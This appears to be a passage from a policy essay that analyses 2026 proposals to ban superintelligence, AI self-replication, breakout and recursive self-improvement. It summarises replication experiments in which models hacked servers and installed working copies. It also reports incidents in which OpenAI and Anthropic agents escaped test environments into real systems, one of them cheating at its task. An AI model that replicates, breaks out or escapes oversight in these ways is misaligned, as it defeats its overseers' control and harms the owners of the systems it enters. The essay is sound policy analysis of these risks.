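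Two of the plan's authors, Dave Kasten and Tolga Bilge, commented on drafts of the essay. ControlAI's later writing partly addresses the complaint about incentives.

### Superintelligence and its precursors

By 2026 ControlAI sharply distinguished superintelligence from its precursors. Leahy and Alfour define superintelligence as AI powerful enough to "outsmart, outdo and outcompete" humanity. Precursors are the tools, techniques and resources critical to developing it, including compute and AI systems already in use.

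ControlAI thinks that any country should ban superintelligence without waiting for others, because an uncontrollable system threatens the country that builds it as much as anyone else. But armies, scientists and businesses rely on precursors, so a country that gave them up alone would fall behind. ControlAI therefore proposes conditional agreements on precursors, which take effect only once enough countries have joined. Members would monitor each other, and a country that broke the rules could face sanctions, export controls or, as a last resort, force used in self-defence.

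This is why ControlAI opposes a ban on new data centres in the US alone, which had been proposed in Congress as a moratorium bill. Leahy and Alfour argue that companies would put the money into better algorithms, use their existing data centres or build new ones abroad, and that Chinese companies would carry on regardless. A forum commenter had made a similar objection to *A Narrow Path* in 2024, saying the plan's main weakness was that monitoring large data centres does little to stop algorithmic progress.

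As evidence for the power of algorithms, Leahy and Alfour cite Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher. He estimates that GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, may have originally cost about $43,000 to train and that an equivalent model now costs about $73. They describe this as a more than 500-fold improvement in training efficiency.

Cheaper hardware explains part of the fall, however. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the growth in computation per dollar at 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, hardware alone would have cut the cost about sixfold in seven years, leaving a roughly 94-fold gain from better methods, or about 1.9-fold a year. This is slower than most of the estimates for larger models, perhaps because some improvements help small models less, but it would still be enough to undermine a fixed compute limit within a decade or so.

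A conditional agreement solves the problem of who goes first, but companies would keep improving their algorithms while governments waited for enough countries to join. Because nobody can yet test directly for superintelligence, even ControlAI's unconditional ban would depend in practice on monitoring its precursors.

### The British bill

ControlAI has since turned the plan into a draft law. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a law that would prohibit developing superintelligence in the UK, restrict its precursors and start negotiations on a global agreement. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in September 2026 as the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the penalties could include large fines and imprisonment.

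The bill defines the forbidden system as AI that can seriously harm national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". A court would find this easier to apply than a comparison with human intelligence, and a developer could not escape it by arguing that its system was bad at some unrelated task. But the definition might also cover a specialised hacking program that could disable the police's computers, which is dangerous but not superintelligent. As with the draft treaty's definition, nobody could safely test for the full ability.

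The restrictions on precursors would apply in Britain whether or not other countries adopted them, which is in tension with Leahy and Alfour's case for conditional agreements. The bill is unlikely to pass, because Parliament rarely passes bills of this kind without the government's support. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government rejected the approach even though more than 70 MPs and peers had asked it to back the ban.

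## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, combines a property ban with a compute limit. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and forbid AI systems with any of six "precursor" traits, regardless of how much compute they used. It would also pause the development of systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence set safety rules.

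### The definition of superintelligence

According to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026), a system counts as superintelligent under the bill if it either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

An earlier one-page summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold than the bill. It covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A system that only matched human professionals at law, accounting and programming might well meet that description, so the summary would have banned AGI too. The same system would be legal under the bill's first definition, because it is no better than people and three professions are not most domains.

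The new wording is still hard to apply because the answer depends on which people a court compares the system with. Hardly any adults could solve a problem from the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where GPT-6 Astra scored 98%. Astra may already outperform an average adult in most intellectual domains, but it probably doesn't outperform the best specialists in most of them. Somebody also has to list the domains, and the meaning of "most" depends on whether medicine counts as one domain or as forty specialties.

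The British bill avoids this problem because its only test is whether a system can defeat human authorities. The second American definition is similar, and close to the one in MIRI's draft treaty. It has the same drawback: nobody could safely test for the ability. According to the one-page summary, the new department would "supervise the destruction" of any superintelligence, but a system that really could disempower humanity might not let officials destroy it. MIRI addressed this by treating unauthorised training above the compute limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Sanders and Casar would instead forbid abilities they expect to appear earlier.

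### The precursor traits

The bill defines a precursor trait as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and then lists six, as Del Schlangen explains in Reason, a libertarian magazine. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of them. Schlangen's article and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them describe five:

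1. automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development
2. getting round restrictions to hack into computers
3. giving "uplift", or meaningful help, to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
4. deceiving humans
5. modifying its own functions

The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands. In its September announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office named this as an example of the abilities the ban would cover.

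Some of these "precursor" traits need not lead to superintelligence. An AI that automates AI research plainly could, but help with chemical weapons is dangerous for other reasons, and a program can provide it without being a step towards anything more general. MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers redirected to search for toxic molecules, would probably break the rule.

Deception is the broadest of the traits. Most chatbots can bluff in a card game if a user asks them to, so a ban on the ability to deceive would cover nearly all of them. A ban on models that mislead their users without being asked would be much narrower, but inspectors would need evidence of how a model behaves, not just of what it can do.

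The list of forbidden acts closes some gaps in other rules. The bill counts a company's purely internal use of its own system as deployment, whereas the EU's law may not reach a model that a company keeps for its own research. The bill also makes it illegal to "possess" a banned system, which covers models that foreign companies publish for download. Congress cannot stop a Chinese company from training such a model in China, but under this bill an American who kept a copy could be breaking the law.

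### The pause at 10^25 operations

The compute limit of 10^25 operations is the same figure used in the EU's AI Act and ControlAI's proposed training licence, but the consequence is harsher. According to Stan, the pause would take effect immediately and last until the department was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call reports that they would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. The limit would therefore be a cap during the pause and a licensing threshold afterwards.

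Nobody can say how long the first stage would last. Government departments nearly always have some vacancies, and companies might go to court over whether this one was "fully staffed". A president could also shorten the pause by hiring quickly and writing lenient rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

Better algorithms would weaken the pause in the meantime, by about tenfold a year if Epoch AI's best guess is right. The sponsors' one-page summary contains nothing like MIRI's ban on research into training methods. The precursor ban would restrict AI systems that do such research, but people could still do it.

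### What each track catches

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The pause would stop a company from training another model like it, which seems wasteful because such a model could not automate AI research and would be poor at hacking by current standards. The precursor ban probably would not cover it, unless courts read "deceiving humans" very broadly. However, regulators can apply the pause before training begins, when nobody knows for certain what the model will be able to do, so it would also stop a run of the same size that was going to produce something far more dangerous.

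If a company distilled GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills into a small model using 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the limit, the pause would not apply, but the precursor ban would, because the model could break into computers. The ban would also apply if a later method produced the same skills with a hundredth of the compute.

A small model could escape both if nobody has noticed its dangerous trait. According to the one-page summary, the department would monitor "frontier AI systems at all stages of the lifecycle", but it may never notice a developer that stays below 10^25 operations.

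The penalties may help prevent evasion, since they also cover attempts to "circumvent" the pause and the prohibitions. Companies that split a training run between them to stay below the limit could be guilty even if no single company crossed it. But prosecutors would have to show why the companies split the run. Motive can be hard to infer from compute alone. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main run, for example, fell just short of 10^25 FLOP, which is not enough to tell whether the developer was avoiding a threshold.

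### Whether the bill would outlaw current AI

When introducing the bill, its sponsors said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both abilities, so Schlangen concludes that, by the sponsors' own account, it would outlaw the leading companies' existing AI. He concedes that people could dispute whether AI has "greatly" accelerated research, even after the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's help. But the bill also bans systems that "automate" research, without qualifying that word.

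He seems to be right about the text. A press release doesn't settle what a law means, but OpenAI itself rates Astra's cyber abilities as "critical", and it would be hard to argue in court that a model with that rating cannot hack.

The sponsors might not see this as an objection, because if the companies have already lost control, the law should cover their current models. The sponsors' announcement cites a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped the company's control, and presents the bill as a way to hold AI companies to their own promises. Meta had said it would "stop development" and OpenAI that it would "halt further development" if their systems became too advanced for their safeguards, and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023.

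*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes two supporters who work at AI companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path.

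Casar has also said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs. These statements are harder to reconcile with a ban on possession. A hospital laboratory that uses one of the best general models to analyse its data would have to give up the model if it could also hack.

According to the one-page summary, the department would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", so it could let developers remove a trait and keep the rest of the model. That may work for some weapons knowledge, which a developer can try to filter out of the training data. It is much less promising for AI research, because writing training code takes many of the same skills as writing complicated software for a bank. Removing those skills would make the model worse at programming, which is a large part of what the developer's customers pay for.

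### Vague terms and prison sentences

"Could lead to" is a very loose test, since longer memory, cleaner data and cheaper chips could all lead to superintelligence. The phrase matters little if the six traits are a complete list, because then it only explains why they are there. But if they are examples, a prosecutor could use it to add others.

The first trait is also hard to apply, because engineers have long used software that automates a small part of AI research by trying out different training settings and keeping the best. The bill refers to "the process" of research and development, so one could argue that it bans only systems that do the whole job. That reading would let a company automate everything except a final human approval.

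American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. The department could reduce that risk by defining the terms in its rules, with help from the scientific advisory board that the bill would create. But if the precursor ban takes effect at once, as the pause does, developers will have to obey it before anyone has defined its terms.

People who violate the act could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". They compare the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Schlangen objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American law, recklessness usually means knowing of a serious risk and ignoring it without good reason.

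Recklessness seems a sensible legal standard for the developers of the largest models. ControlAI's lobbying guide asks only for a law against deliberate development, but that would give companies a reason not to check what their models can do. If a company's last model could hack and it trains a larger one without precautions, it can hardly claim it had no warning.

The recklessness standard looks much harsher when applied to people who only possess or fund a system. A graduate student who downloads a model after reading that it might be good at hacking has arguably ignored a known risk, and so has an investor in the company that made it. Congress could keep the standard for developers and require intent for everyone else.

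### Acting without China

Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". He had earlier urged President Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping to reach an enforceable and verifiable deal. Trump sees the race as the reason not to stop, and said in the week the sponsors unveiled the bill that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

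In reply, the sponsors point to the bill's international provisions, which would make it US policy to seek agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to prevent its development elsewhere. In Grabien's short clip *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar compares this to Cold War agreements. He also rejects leaving each company to act on its own tolerance for risk, which he says "is not how this works in any other industry".

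Supporters of the British bill rely on ControlAI's argument that an uncontrollable system endangers the country that builds it. Pinsent Masons, the law firm that publishes Out-Law, quotes one supporter describing superintelligence as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

But this argument supports only the permanent ban on superintelligence, not the pause or the precursor ban. Leahy and Alfour would restrict precursors only by conditional agreement, whereas the Sanders bill would restrict them immediately and unilaterally. Its sponsors could say that an American pause would make an offer to China more credible, but the pause would also give China less reason to accept, because the US would already have stopped.

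### Sanders's earlier bill on data centres

Six months earlier, in March 2026, Sanders had introduced a bill that would restrict only the physical inputs to AI, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214), alongside Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from AI, and restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without such protections.

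The bill's findings quote warnings from industry leaders, according to *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026). Elon Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that it could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The sponsors were worried about much more than loss of control. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Ocasio-Cortez also cites government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and rising electricity bills.

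This would be the easiest of the American proposals to verify, because nobody would have to define superintelligence or count FLOP. A large data centre needs land, building permits and a power supply, so an inspector can see whether anyone is building one without expertise in AI.

A moratorium would also do the least to stop a dangerous model soon. It would slow the growth of the largest runs, but companies could still carry out any run that fits in today's data centres. Microsoft's existing site in Atlanta could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about two months, whereas S. 5493 would stop a run of that size on the first day.

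The moratorium would also affect much more than frontier AI, because the same buildings often serve both AI and ordinary cloud customers. The Data Center Coalition, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, said it would limit internet capacity, slow critical services and eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs, though as an industry group it has an obvious interest in saying so.

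It is unclear whether passing S. 5493 would end the construction moratorium. The earlier bill calls for a law against products that threaten working families, privacy, civil rights and the future of humanity. S. 5493 deals mainly with the threat to humanity's future, so if Congress passed both bills, the moratorium might stay in force.

### Narrower bills on self-improvement

By November, Casar was looking for a bill that could pass. He posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X and told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against it would be an important priority in the new Congress. He thought it might even win Republican votes. Unlike the ban on superintelligence, this one would be temporary, applying "until we have better control on the situation".

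Asked on the podcast how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to S. 5493. That bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it, so a narrow bill would probably have to use the first precursor trait, which would raise the same arguments over "automate" and "greatly accelerate". It could instead ban only the full loop, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. That would be clearer and would allow most current engineering, but a company could comply by having a person approve each new model while AI did nearly all of the work.

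A narrow bill would drop the traits that least fit the idea of a precursor, such as help with weapons. If it also dropped the 10^25 compute limit, the government would lose its simplest way of finding the developers it most needs to inspect. A ban on self-improvement restricts what happens inside a company, so enforcing it requires knowing which companies to inspect.

Representative Ro Khanna of California plans to introduce a broad AI regulation bill with a similar provision, a temporary ban on recursive AI, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

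### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals has become law. Cappelletti considers S. 5493 unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker AI rules. S. 4214 was referred to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day Sanders introduced it (U.S. Senate, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers*, 2026).

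| Proposal | What it would restrict | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| S. 5493, Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, six precursor traits, and training with 10^25 or more operations | Introduced in September 2026 |
| S. 4214, AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Building and upgrading AI data centres | Referred to committee in March 2026 |
| Casar's "skinny bill" | Recursive self-improvement | Proposed in November 2026 for the next Congress |
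| Khanna's bill | Recursive AI, temporarily, with wider regulation | Announced in September 2026 |
| UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Superintelligence and its precursors | Introduced in September 2026; the government opposes it |

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed lapses that day. Sanders and Casar would then have to reintroduce their bill, and could use the new version to define recursive self-improvement and to say who, apart from developers, should face prison.

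## Bans on autonomous replication and breakout, judged by tests and incidents

An AI system replicates autonomously when it copies itself to other machines and keeps the copies running without human help. Scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 called this a red line, and ControlAI's plan would prohibit the related ability to break out of a computing environment. Replication looks easier to ban than superintelligence because it is a specific act, and researchers have spent several years testing models for it. They still disagree about which models can do it.

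A ban on all self-copying software would be far too broad, since it would cover computer worms, which existed long before language models. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes a 1,791-byte program that trains a tiny language model on the program's own code. The model then writes the code for the next generation, all inside a sandbox with no network access. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes a software agent that rents commercial servers with Bitcoin and copies itself onto them. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a ban should cover either program.

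The main worry is a capable system that spreads faster than people can remove it. Such a system has to rent or steal computing power, copy its weights (the file of parameters) and supporting software to the new machine, and get them working. It then has to keep running while people try to shut it down. If it rents its machines, it also needs an income.

### Testing the parts separately

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a test called RepliBench in 2025. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining resources, obtaining the model's weights, installing a copy and keeping it running. One task requires the model to pass financial services' identity checks, and another requires it to buy computing power from a cloud provider.

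According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The strongest models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install copies and keep them running. AISI considered them unlikely to succeed in the real world, where the tasks are harder and a model must complete several in a row without anyone noticing.

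RepliBench scores each task separately, which makes it hard to judge from the results whether a model can replicate autonomously. A model that completed each of four steps 60% of the time would complete all four only 13% of the time if it had one try at each, but it would do much better with unlimited tries.

### The Fudan experiments

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole process at once in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They told two open models to copy themselves on the computer already running them, and counted a trial as a success if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine trials out of ten and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in five. Neither model refused in any trial. In one failed trial, a system shut down its own model while trying to fix a fault.

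OpenAI and Google had reported that their stronger models could not do this. In a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues tested 32 systems, and 11 succeeded at least once in ten trials. This time, each system had to log in to a separate container (a lightweight virtual machine) and install the copy there. The researchers deliberately left some necessary software off the installation list, so the system had to work out what was missing.

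The copying took real planning, but it was more like moving a program to a new computer than escaping from one. The prompt contained the login details, and the system's own folder held its weights and startup scripts. Nobody tried to stop the copying or remove the copy afterwards, and the system didn't have to pay for anything. The experiments showed that fairly small models could install themselves, which is only one part of the danger.

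In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) read the larger Fudan study as weak evidence for autonomous replication and RepliBench as weak evidence against it. They rated the overall case "Speculative". Their review covers models only up to mid-2025.

### Replication after a break-in

A newer test by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, no longer gives the agent access to the target server. The agent has to break in before installing a working model there (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*).

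| Model | Release | Refusals | Working copies, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 43 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 42 of 127 | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
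| Qwen3.6-27B | Not given | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

Opus 4 broke into the server every time but produced a working copy only twice, which fits AISI's finding that installation is harder than obtaining computing power. In a separate demonstration, after one prompt, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy broke into the next machine, and the chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

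The servers were easy targets because each had a deliberate flaw and none of the usual defences. The agent also did not have to search for a target. On the open internet, it would have to find a vulnerable server with suitable AI chips, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main obstacle.

The Claude and GPT models copied the weights of a Qwen model, because their own weights stay on their developers' servers. The 81% figure therefore doesn't mean that Opus 4.6 could steal its own weights and run them, which would probably also take far more hardware.

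As models have improved at these tasks, the companies have relaxed their rules on replication. Anthropic's safety policy once required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate autonomously. In 2024 the company downgraded this to a checkpoint, and Air and colleagues report that the 2026 version of the policy no longer lists replication among the abilities that trigger those safeguards. OpenAI has moved replication to a research category that does not delay releases.

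### Why the results differ

Much of the dispute comes from differences between the tests. The table uses Pan and colleagues' comparison of earlier tests by two developers and METR.

| Test | Model the agent had to install | Where | How it got access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Mistral-7B, a small open model | Google cloud server | Cloud account |
| OpenAI | Mistral-7B | Container | Bitcoin wallet |
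| METR | GPT-J, an older open model | Amazon cloud server | Cloud account |
| Fudan, 2024 | Itself | Same computer | Already had it |
| Fudan, 2025 | Itself | Separate container | Login details in the prompt |
| Palisade, 2026 | Itself, or a Qwen model for Claude and GPT | Separate container or server | Break-in |

The Fudan team did not test the closed models that OpenAI and Google had cleared. It reasoned that if weaker models could replicate, the companies had probably failed to bring out the full ability of their stronger ones. That is plausible, but the Fudan team's easier task might also explain the difference. The companies had not published enough about their agent software for outsiders to check.

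Time limits can also affect test results. Pan and colleagues stopped their smaller systems after 40 minutes and gave the larger ones two hours. In Palisade's test, late failures usually came from slow file transfers or from the agent running out of working memory, so allowing more time might have produced more successes.

A legal test would also need a pass mark. A system that succeeds in 10% of attempts will fail ten in a row about 35% of the time, so some of the 21 systems that never succeeded at Fudan may have had the ability. Even Opus 4's 6% success rate is high for a harm that needs to happen only once, because an agent with that rate would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts.

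A regulator could settle these arguments by specifying the task, the assistance, the time limit and the number of trials. Inspectors could then say whether a model had passed that test, but not whether it could keep running outside the laboratory. Uuk and colleagues point out that researchers may never be able to responsibly run realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities. For example, testing whether anyone could remove a model from the internet would mean releasing it there, which nobody should do.

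### The July 2026 incident

The OpenAI agent that got out of its test environment and into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 was trying to do well on a cybersecurity test. The security expert Alan Woodward said that the agent had cheated at its task and had "not gone rogue" (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*).

A ban on the event would not depend on that distinction. The agent entered systems without permission, and logs can establish this whatever its aim was. A ban on the ability would have applied as soon as the model could do this, but the developer or an inspector would have had to discover the ability before the agent used it.

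The incidents Anthropic disclosed on July 30 complicate the distinction. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Claude models accessed three organisations' systems because somebody had left the test environments connected to the internet. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access. InfoQ (2026) adds that the models used basic techniques and did not try to copy themselves out.

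An event ban would make both companies liable, because both companies' models broke into real systems. Under a ban on the ability to escape, OpenAI's incident would be strong evidence against its model. Anthropic's incidents would prove much less because nothing confined its models, although they do prove that the models could attack real computers. A law that covers "breakout" should therefore say whether it means leaving a confined environment, entering somebody else's system, or both.

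An event can also go unnoticed. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but missed a fourth from January 2026, which it discovered in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. If the penalty for an incident were deleting the model, a company would have a strong reason not to search so thoroughly. An event ban therefore needs outside access to the logs, and probably a lighter penalty for companies that report their own incidents.

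A regulator could also treat an incident as evidence that a model has a banned ability. After a breakout, the developer would have to restrict every copy of the model until it could show that the incident would not recur, not just repair the test environment. This rule would come too late to protect the first victim, but it would stop a company from dismissing each breach as an isolated accident.

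### How well a ban would work

Enforcement is easiest while the developer still controls the model. A regulator can order a company to shut down its servers, but once a model has replicated, people would have to find and disable every copy. In Palisade's tests each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. Qwen3.6-27B is also free to download, so a new ban on the ability to replicate would not remove the copies people already have.

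As with any ban on abilities, failing a test does little to show that a model lacks the banned ability. Refusals are little reassurance either. GPT-5.4 refused more than half of Palisade's requests, but a third of the attempts it did make succeeded. With an open model, anyone can remove the training that makes it refuse.

The hardest problem is that the skills involved are useful. Copying files, installing software and starting a server are ordinary system administration, and companies pay for AI agents that do them well. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests replication by asking an agent to balance the load on a model, which can mean starting more copies when demand rises. That would be part of the job in a real data centre, so a workable ban would have to forbid only unauthorised copying.

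Permission is easier to check than ability, since a data centre can record who approved each copy. But a company could get around a ban on replication "without human help" by having an employee approve hundreds of copies at once without looking at them. An agent could also install a different model and give it the same instructions. Pan and colleagues' definition requires the copy to have the same functions as the original, so it might not cover this case, even if the second model carried on the first one's work.

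As with any property ban, regulators would have more developers to watch as algorithms improved. Qwen3.6-27B already runs on a single A100, which rents for one or two dollars an hour.

### Whether a compute cap could do the same work

Larger and more capable models tend to replicate more reliably. Across the systems in Pan and colleagues' 2025 study, success rate had a correlation of 0.69 with a general ability score, so the score accounts for about half of the variation. Size alone is a poor guide, because a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters succeeded in 70% of trials, the same rate as a Mistral model with 123 billion.

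The two models in the first Fudan study took roughly 6 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, judging by their size and training data. MIRI's cap of 10^24 would have prohibited both, but a cap at 10^25 would have allowed them.

By 2026 even MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP might not have been low enough. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which copied itself in 13% of Palisade's trials, has about 3 billion active parameters. It would have to train on about 56 trillion tokens to reach the cap, far more than the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. It took control of the target server in 81% of attempts, compared with 36% for its predecessor, which has the same number of parameters and never produced a working copy. Some of that gain may have come from extra training, but it shows that a small model can acquire these skills quickly.

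A cap can't replace a replication ban, though it could limit how dangerous a replicating system is. Defenders can probably remove a small model that spreads only to badly protected servers. A system that finds new flaws in well-defended servers would be much harder to stop, and a low enough cap might keep anyone from building one for a few years. Aguirre's cap is too high for that, since it would probably allow GPT-6 Astra, which can already find such flaws.

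## Bans on self-improvement, judged by how AI companies measure it

Self-improvement is the hardest of the proposed properties to write into a law because no single event marks when it has happened. Replication has such an event, since a model has replicated once a working copy is running on another machine. But hundreds of people and programs contribute to a new model, and AI can take over their work gradually. The word "self" is also misleading, because in practice a model helps a company build the next model rather than altering itself.

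In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and writes that it has not reached that point. A ban using this definition would therefore outlaw nothing Anthropic does today. A ban on all AI help with AI research would outlaw most of the company's daily work, so legislators have to choose a point in between.

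### From writing code to training a successor

| What AI does | What people still do | Practice in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes code for AI research | Set the task and review the result | Routine |
| Runs experiments | Choose the ideas and interpret the results | Common, often for hours at a time |
| Chooses research directions | Approve or reject the choice | Early signs at most |
| Trains its successor | Nothing essential | Not yet |

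Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its software, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's agents also run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. There is less evidence for the third row. In autumn 2026, the evaluator METR found that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

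The second and third rows are already becoming harder to tell apart. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. A person who can test only three ideas has to choose them carefully. If agents can test three hundred and rank the results, that person may still approve the top result but has made much less of the decision.

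### The companies' own thresholds

AI companies have faced the same drafting problem in their safety policies, which call for stronger precautions once AI contributes enough to AI research. The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| Company | Threshold, in short | What it measures | Consequence |
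|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI | Rate of progress and its cause | Risk assessment in published reports |
| OpenAI, "High" | The equivalent of giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Help to staff | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI researcher, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | Ability, or calendar time | A halt to development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards |
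| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI use that substantially speeds up progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Rate of progress | Tighter security and a safety review |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI that could replace any Google team working on AI, at similar cost | Ability | Still tighter security and a safety review |

If AI doubled a company's rate of progress, the company could be over Anthropic's threshold and Google DeepMind's first one, but still far below the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's "Critical" category. The companies also measure speed-ups against different baselines. If progress was unusually quick in 2023, for example, doubling the fastest sustained rate is harder than doubling an average rate.

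Anthropic has rewritten its threshold several times as its models approached it. In March 2025, it separated the ability to automate entry-level AI research from the ability to dramatically accelerate progress. By February 10, 2026, it had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the entry-level work, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

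Two weeks later the company published a complete rewrite of the policy. The new version described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April, Anthropic clarified that this meant doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not just researchers' productivity. The company called the change minor, but productivity would probably double first, because faster researchers still have to wait for training runs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. According to a summary by Ajeya Cotra of METR, it now compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much.

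The consequences also became less automatic. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The 2025 policy would have required Anthropic, if a model could do entry-level research, to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of that model pursuing its own goals. The 2026 rewrite relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports, and in the April clarification Anthropic says it remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it.

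Each revision may have been reasonable. Progress in capabilities is arguably closer to the real danger than automating a junior job is. But a company that writes its own threshold can always find a reasonable revision when the old wording becomes inconvenient, so a legal ban would need a definition that companies cannot change.

In early November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had already met it. She based this on METR's public assessment of the company, but had not worked on that assessment herself.

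### How METR assessed Anthropic

METR published that assessment on November 5. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff had worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

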